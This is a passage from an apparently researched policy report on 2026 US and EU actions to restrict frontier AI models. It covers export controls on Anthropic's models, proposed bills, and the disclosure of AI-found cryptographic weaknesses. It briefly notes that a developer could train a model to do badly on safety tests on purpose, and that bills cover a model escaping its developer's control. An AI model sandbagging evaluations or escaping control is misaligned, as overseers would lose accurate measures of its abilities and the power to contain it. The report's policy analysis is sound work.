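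Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The restriction also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Checking account holders would not have been enough, because many businesses connect their own software to Anthropic's models, so a foreign employee can use a model without having an account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised these businesses to trace every internal tool that might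 pass requests to either model.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known flaws that other commercial models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with such a narrow weakness would stop new releases across the industry. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

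Lutnick's letter gave no technical details, so outsiders must rely mainly on the account of a company with a lot to lose. The government's concern was reasonable in principle, since a customer who fully bypassed Fable's safeguards would have had the abilities of Mythos 5. Outsiders cannot check whether this technique came close to a full bypass.

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. The NSA, the Treasury's chief information officer and the White House science office joined the technical discussions, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 stayed under the order. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure.

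On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then it had added safeguards against the technique. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what the company had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting to be told;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
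- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane noted that his letter set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The specific terms of the commitments are undisclosed, so the public cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping them. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a phrase that could mean much more than fixing one weakness.

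### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked whether the department had first consulted and given public notice, as the section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

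The other was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave this fear some basis. But the provision is tied to listed countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreigner, including Canadians. Officials could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer might use an account opened in Canada, but by that reasoning the regulation's list of countries would limit very little.

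The order also depended on two new readings of export law. The first treated the model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item. The AI Diffusion Rule had applied to weights, which are files that can be sent abroad. Lutnick's letter instead named the two models and did not identify any item they were required for. The definition has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but that was long before anyone sold models like these.

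The second treated remote access as an export. Fable's users had only hosted access, so they did not receive its weights. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Its rule on deemed exports likewise applies only to a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person.

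Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release. It compares the case with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government could reply that foreign rivals can distil a model from its answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. That reply has some force, but distillation takes a huge number of answers, and the order also stopped a user who asked only one question.

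The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, in which an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This would fit the danger better, since it might cover dangerous answers but not harmless ones. Lutnick's letter doesn't use this theory, however. Its legal case is strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights directly. Even the encryption controls of the 1990s applied to code that left the country.

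### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, and the company had made Fable 5 central to its development work. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that the company also planned to seek a preliminary ruling against enforcement. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

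Legion argued that the order went beyond the government's powers under the export laws. It had to argue roughly this because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, wanted to prevent a precedent. In Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

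*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the order. As in the *Progressive* case in 1979, the government ended the dispute before a court could decide whether its theory was lawful, and it remains free to use that theory again.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had shown the model to the government and planned to open it to everyone, but officials asked for a limited release first. OpenAI gave them the partners' names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and wrote that this was not quite the best process. The company described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

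On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios, as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI's 12-day wait was much shorter than the two months for which Anthropic had chosen to hold back its Mythos-class models, but the voluntary framework meant to govern the government's requests did not yet exist. Nobody ordered OpenAI to comply, though it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening.

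### The unpublished framework

The government finished the framework on time at the start of August. It was meant to set benchmarks and timelines for new models and decide who could use them in the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) adds that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

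More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework's text. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when the technology-policy specialist Adam Conner wrote about it for the legal site Lawfare, and does not appear to have been published since. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

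There are good reasons to classify the tests. A developer that had seen the questions could train a model to do badly on them deliberately, and a foreign government could learn what worries American officials. Those reasons do not explain why the review's steps and deadlines should also be secret.

### The September accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had just told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control. On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates for these layers, according to a White House statement reported by CNA.

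| Layer | Its job | What the companies agreed to do, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent unintended access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
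| External auditor | Test the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Review the audits and make the company act on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. A company that ignored it could face embarrassment and possibly the government's displeasure. The accord does not set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. Each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board, so the accord's effect will depend heavily on how independent the auditors and boards are and whether they publish anything.

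### Whether this is licensing

A licensing system forbids an activity until an official permits it. The United States does not license AI models in that sense, since no statute requires a developer to ask permission before releasing one to Americans. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that the administration has nevertheless built the functional equivalent. It decides which standards models must meet, influences who gets early access and decided when the public could have GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the executive order as an involuntary approval system in practice.

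The libertarian Cato Institute is more concerned about the lack of rules, objecting that the executive can punish a company without a specific statute, a published threshold, stated reasons or an appeal. It also cites Emil Michael, a vice chair of the AI task force Trump created in October, who said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". This gives companies good reason to agree to requests that are formally voluntary.

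The administration maintains that the system is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the executive order supports this. Officials can also point out that the June order formally restricted only foreigners and lasted less than three weeks. In September, Lutnick told Axios that the government now trusted Anthropic, saying "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). He meant this as reassurance, but it also fits the critics' account.

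The critics seem right that developers can't safely treat the government's requests as optional. "Licensing" may overstate what developers get, because a licence normally sets out what its holder may do. If the person close to Anthropic was right, the company had official approval for Fable 5 and lost the use of it three days after launch. Developers may therefore have to wait for permission without being able to rely on it afterwards. But the public evidence consists mainly of one order and one request, both from June. The framework may have made the process more regular since then, though nobody outside can confirm this while its text is unpublished.

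Legion filed a suit against the government even though it was only a customer, so Cato overstates the problem in claiming that a company has no way to bring the government to court. Getting a ruling in time is difficult, however. A company may lose most of its advantage in a few weeks, and the government can withdraw an order before a judge rules on it.

The secrecy also makes the government's motives hard to judge. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national-security blacklist. There is no proof that this dispute led to the June order, and Conner accepts that the order may have been legitimate. He worries more about how officials could use the same power, for example by approving one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and excluding the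 other.

### Small and open-weight developers

The White House showed the finished framework to selected companies in August. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. Companies that have read the framework can plan a release around it. Others may not learn that their model is covered until an official calls, and they are less likely to have staff in Washington who can meet officials every day for two weeks.

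A review also hurts some developers more than others. Thirty days is a quarter of a four-month lead over the nearest rival, but all of a one-month lead. Small developers may never reach the threshold, in which case the secrecy does them little harm, but the threshold is secret too, so they have to guess whether they will reach it.

The export power works best on closed models, because their developers can turn them off. The regulations make an exception for widely distributed software, so the government probably could not require an export license for an open-weight model once its developer had published it. Officials would have to intervene before then. The AI Diffusion Rule had the same gap. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained unrestricted.

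Washington has less control over foreign developers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions on American releases could give Chinese rivals a victory. Chinese open models were already only months behind American models at hacking. Customers who lost Fable 5 for 19 days would probably have done better with another American model than with a Chinese one, so the immediate gain to Chinese companies was likely small. The greater harm may come later, if foreign customers avoid depending on a product that Washington can switch off. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

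### The European Union's power to restrict a model

The European Union can also take a model off its market. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can first demand documents and examine the model, including through its source code. It can also start a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers adequate measures against a serious risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision. Anthropic's commitments to Lutnick served a similar purpose, but they rest on a letter that its author can reverse.

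| | June order on Anthropic | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An export law, read in a new way | An article written for AI models |
| Reasons | A stated risk without technical details | The exact grounds for the measure |
| Hearing | None before the order | Normally at least ten working days to respond; afterwards in urgent cases |
| Area | Foreigners everywhere | The EU market |
| Penalties | Prison and fines | Fines only |
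| Court review | Narrowed by the 2018 Act | Available in the EU courts, which can suspend a decision while they consider it |

The Commission also has wide discretion, since "necessary and appropriate" is an imprecise threshold for restricting a model. The difference is that it must explain its decision to the provider, and judges can decide whether the explanation is good enough. If Fable's weakness had been as serious as American officials feared, ten working days of argument could have given attackers a head start, although the exception for urgent cases is meant to prevent this. The power was only four months old in early December, so it is too soon to know how quickly the Commission would act.

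The European power, unlike American export controls, applies to every company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. For example, the Commission could require Z.ai to stop offering a model to Europeans, but could not retrieve weights they had already downloaded.

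## Publishing security findings made by AI models in 2026

Limiting who can use a model doesn't settle what to publish when someone uses it to find a security weakness. This question became urgent in 2026 for encryption, which protects banking, email and software updates. In March, researchers at Google had to decide what to publish about an attack they had worked out themselves.

### Google's proof without the method

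The Google researchers claimed that a quantum computer could break elliptic-curve signatures, which Bitcoin and many websites use, with fewer resources than experts had thought. Quantum computers can solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers, but nobody has built one large enough to break these signatures. The researchers withheld their circuits, which are the sequences of operations the computer would run. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without revealing the method behind it.

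A simple zero-knowledge proof uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Your friend becomes convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which one is red. In 1987 the Patent Office briefly imposed a secrecy order on an early use of this idea, a method of proving identity.

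In a public mailing list discussion of the paper, *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (Tiepelt and Ivezic, 2026), Marin Ivezic pointed out that other people could verify the claims about the circuits without seeing the circuits themselves. Google's proof is therefore stronger evidence than the hashes Anthropic published for its unrepaired software flaws, since a hash does not show that the document behind it is correct. However, the proof does not establish when someone will be able to run the circuits, which also depends on how quickly engineers improve the hardware.

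Every rival also learned from the proof that such circuits exist. Marcel Tiepelt found Google's numbers unsurprising and thought the researchers had probably used optimisations similar to those in published work. If he was right, a capable group could rebuild much of what Google withheld. The technique is therefore better at giving users a credible warning than at slowing experts.

### HAWK

In the spring of 2026 Claude Mythos Preview found programming errors in several widely used encryption libraries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that the model had since found flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic schemes. The main flaw was in HAWK, a digital signature scheme of the kind browsers use to check that a website is genuine. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards,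 had asked in 2022 for more signature schemes that quantum computers could not break, and HAWK had reached the third round of review.

HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could use a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but they had not settled whether anyone could feasibly find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the Anthropic researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices.

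For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If each step took equally long, the older attack would have needed about 28,000 years on the same machine. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but their keys would have had to double in size to provide the intended security. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so larger keys would have removed most of the reason to use it.

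Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its research to the American government and some companies. On 28 July it published the attack and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition about 17 hours later, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though they had had weeks to check the mathematics.

This case suited coordinated disclosure unusually well. HAWK's authors were easy to find and could remove the danger by themselves. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication exposed no users and nobody had to install a patch. The published code attacks only the smallest version, which the authors had offered as a challenge. Matthew Green notes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that anyone can confirm the attack by running this code. Publication also deprived competitors of a possible secret advantage,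 since a government that had found the same weakness and kept quiet could have exploited it for years if HAWK had become a standard.

Anthropic's second result, a faster attack on AES, was harder to check. AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind, and its 128-bit version scrambles data in ten rounds. Mythos Preview made an existing attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it to test it. The model took about a week to find the improvement, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look right. A developer may therefore hold a result for weeks before it knows whether the result is correct or dangerous.

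In the July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system already in use, and said academia, government and industry would all have to help answer the question. Its next result raised the possibility of such a break in two official standards.

### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found using unreleased Claude models. The most important one describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST standardized in 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use "structured" lattices, whose extra mathematical patterns make the schemes faster and the keys smaller.

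The new algorithm is faster than older ones only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best older attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a key of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power of (1,000 + *n*/2). At *n* = 200 the old attack needs 2²⁰⁰ steps and the new one 2¹¹⁰⁰, so the new one is useless until *n* is above 2,000. It would still be an important discovery, because doubling the key size would add much less security than the designers had assumed.

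Press reports of the computing resources the attack needs are confusing. One online copy of NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says it needs at least "21000" quantum bits, or qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. This should be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, with the exponent lost in formatting. Engineers might one day build a machine with 21,000 qubits, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number also seems to describe operations, not qubits, because The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. A computer can reuse the same qubits for many operations, so it needs far fewer qubits than operations. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*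 refers to billions of reliable qubits, which is still far more than any existing machine has.

Anthropic tried and failed to extend the attack into a practical threat to deployed systems. It still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest schemes of their type, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), but had less long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices, which lack the extra patterns.

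### Two weeks of rumours

Anthropic sent its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. It also volunteered drafts to the American government. In the late 1970s, the NSA had to press academic cryptographers for such drafts. An early copy of a practical attack could, however, have helped the agency spy.

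Other researchers heard that something was coming, and some guessed wrong about what it was. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI and Anthropic could factor large numbers quickly. Fast factoring would threaten RSA, which still protects much of the internet. The Russian article *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later crossed out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation. Elon Musk helped spread the claim that AI researchers had broken RSA.

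On 29 November an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which promised a statement. The group's 21 members came from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, and some had already seen the findings. Many people took the group's existence as a sign that something terrible had happened. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing hours before Anthropic published its papers.

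In a statement released on the same day as the papers, the group described the computing power the attack needs as "galactic". The reviewers found that older attacks on the standards would need far less, though those are also impractical. They advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption, because quantum computers could break RSA much more easily than the new standards. They also expected other researchers to improve the attack soon. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* presents the main open question as whether such improvements could ever make it practical to break the real standards.

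### Whether Anthropic waited too long

Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, objected that speculation had built for weeks over a result with no immediate effect on security. "There was little reason to keep it secret for so long," he said in a statement quoted in Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why people like him had had to reassure the public. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, blames commentators more, arguing that they could have waited for the papers.

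Two weeks is not long to check a result of this kind. In April 2024 the researcher Yilei Chen publicly posted a quantum attack on lattices, and other experts took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. Another claim that would have undermined lattice encryption appeared on 31 July 2026, and three researchers refuted it on 15 August, according to Keyfactor. Had Anthropic posted its paper at once, the first two weeks of discussion might have been just as alarming, but readers would at least have known that the paper was about lattices, not RSA.

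Murray's criticism is stronger if it applies only to the last few days. By Friday 27 November Aaronson could write that the coming result would not endanger any deployed system, so people with access to the findings had apparently reached that conclusion. Anthropic could have said the same in one sentence, without publishing the papers early. Rivals might have learned where to look, but they could have done little with an attack that nobody can run. The private review was reasonable, but the silence about its scope seems to have been a mistake.

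Two weeks would have achieved very little if the attack had been practical. The American government has told its agencies to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030, and most others by 2035. No disclosure deadline is nearly that long. Attackers can also record encrypted traffic now and read it later, so even a quick replacement would not protect messages already sent.

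On 2 December the government said recent AI models posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing encryption. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports that the NSA nevertheless urged operators of national-security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The agency continued to recommend lattice schemes.

### OpenAI's instruction and the PHP flaws

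OpenAI appears to have been more cautious. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's models on mathematical problems whose solutions might break encryption. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that he warned a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI had not confirmed the message. In October it had published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, which worried some leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

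Under the reported instruction, OpenAI's work on encryption continued among people who needed to know about it, but most staff were not to ask the models about encryption or run their own open-ended research. OpenAI therefore seems to have combined two policies, with a few employees searching in secret and the rest not searching.

Chen compared the danger to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of the web. Researchers at the security company Calif had found them using GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, found them separately. PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October. Attempts to exploit the flaws surged, and some organisations took their websites offline.

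The PHP case shows that OpenAI can control little by instructing its own staff. Calif didn't need access to OpenAI's unreleased models, and Wiz's discovery was an independent rediscovery. Encryption research may be different for now, because Anthropic's latest results came from unreleased models and checking those results requires rare expertise. But companies keep releasing stronger models, and OpenAI also publishes weights that outsiders can run without supervision.

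### If a rival searches anyway

A hypothetical case with invented numbers can be used to compare these policies. Suppose a developer's model could find a practical weakness in a widely used encryption scheme today. A hostile rival will find it in 12 months, or in six if it hears that a weakness exists. Replacing the scheme takes 36 months from the first public warning. The table counts the months in which an attacker could use the weakness, assuming that the rival either publishes it at once or exploits it secretly for two years before anyone notices.

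| Developer's policy | Months exposed if the rival publishes | Months exposed if the rival keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Search, and publish the full method at once | 36 | 36 |
| Search, and warn the public without the method | 30 | 30 |
| Search in secret and tell nobody | 36 | 60 |
| Do not search | 36 | 60 |

A warning that leaves out the method works best here, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the weakness is real without revealing the method. The warning has only a modest advantage when replacement takes three years, because the rival finds the weakness long before users have finished. If replacement took three months, as it might for a software flaw with a ready patch, users would finish before the rival found the weakness. Publishing the full method immediately would expose them for all three months.

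A secret search benefits the public only if the developer eventually acts on what it finds. The developer could check whether its next public model would find the same weakness, and delay the release if so. It could also warn a few large operators privately, which would amount to starting coordinated disclosure. Meanwhile, it would have to keep the attack from being stolen, which the NSA failed to do with EternalBlue.

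A company that doesn't search for attacks has none that could leak. Not searching would be the safest policy if nobody else would ever find the weakness, and publishing the method would then create the whole three years of danger. OpenAI's reported instruction therefore makes most sense if rivals are unlikely to search, but in late 2026 they clearly were searching. Anthropic was testing lattices, and on 23 November other researchers published an AI-assisted improvement to a quantum attack on RSA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. Intelligence agencies presumably search too, without publishing.

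Developers that don't search for attacks also give up evidence that a scheme is sound. Three of Anthropic's November papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, which could help NIST choose future standards. Developers could add to this evidence by reporting failed attacks and how much computing they used on them, since publishing only successes gives outsiders an incomplete picture.

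Users can also protect themselves before any developer discloses an attack. The review group recommended combining two schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 5 per cent chance of failing over ten years, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 per cent. A model that is good at mathematics in general might break both, so the real risk is probably higher, but still lower than the risk of relying on either scheme alone.

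## Proposed rules for releasing, restricting and licensing capabilities

The American restrictions of 2026 came either from companies' own decisions or from officials' new reading of an old export law. Think tanks, members of Congress and the companies themselves have proposed rules for future cases. None of the federal bills had become law when Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, surveyed them in November. Most proposals adapt coordinated disclosure, licensing, export control or patents, while a few would have competitors agree on limits among themselves.

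### Warning the government and defenders first

The mildest proposals copy coordinated disclosure. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed that developers report to the government any dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful uses. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a system in which developers and outside testers would report evidence of dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies that could prepare a defence. If a model learned to attack a common type of industrial controller, for example, the coordinator could warn the manufacturers and the Department of Energy.

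Nobody in this system can block a release, so there is no restriction to appeal or lift. The reports remain useful after a rival's release, because officials can learn from one company's results what other companies' models will soon be able to do. But a warning gives defenders no extra time if the developer starts selling the model the same week.

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee et al., 2025) proposes that developers promote wide access to the least risky cyber capabilities, limit riskier ones to vetted users, and deny access to the riskiest by default. Defenders would have priority even at the strictest level. Anthropic and OpenAI did much the same in 2026. The developer decides who gets access, and a rejected applicant can appeal only to the developer. The natural time to relax the restriction would be when attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere.

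Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary government review before release. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that industry objections reduced the review period from 90 days to 30. Defenders who had to wait for a 90-day review would have lost three months of repair time.

### From licences to emergency orders

The idea of licensing frontier models owes a lot to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the training or release of models. They recognised that this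 could slow innovation and favour large companies.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would create an AI testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as pre-market approval. The main proposals of 2026 would instead let developers release models without permission, but give the government a way to stop them in an emergency.

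The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July, gives this power to the commerce secretary. He could suspend all or part of a model's training, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

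- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. Before serving it, he must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. At the hearing the secretary must show adequate evidence, and he must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April at the latest. If he issues a final order on 14 April, it lasts until 13 July, and he can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding. He must lift an order early if the danger passes or the developer meets the order's conditions.

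The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but generally can't challenge a provisional one. An order as short as the 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 could therefore end before a court considered whether the secretary had good grounds for it. The bill also requires him to publish final orders but not provisional ones, although Congress would receive both within three days.

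The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill as the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some uses of export law, but not necessarily a repeat of the June order on Anthropic, because officials could again cite concerns about foreign military intelligence rather than catastrophic risk.

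The bill has no clause that ends a restriction when a rival releases an equivalent model. It does not count dangerous information that people can already get from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. This seems designed to stop developers from using each other's models to justify their own, and so avoid the ratchet in the marginal-risk test. However, the weapons clause covers only help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a free model is publicly available.

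The bill's threshold for a frontier model is a bigger problem, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached that level by October. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. As training methods improve, models with the same abilities will need fewer operations, and more of them will fall outside the law.

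The *FRONTIER Act* has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The bill expires with the current Congress in early January, so she would have to reintroduce it.

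### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill that would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models. The negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models, and companies could challenge such a block in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In November Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk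 in the next Congress (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill to lawmakers in October, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as early and private. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The judge could suspend the model only if it posed an imminent risk of harming more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

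| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
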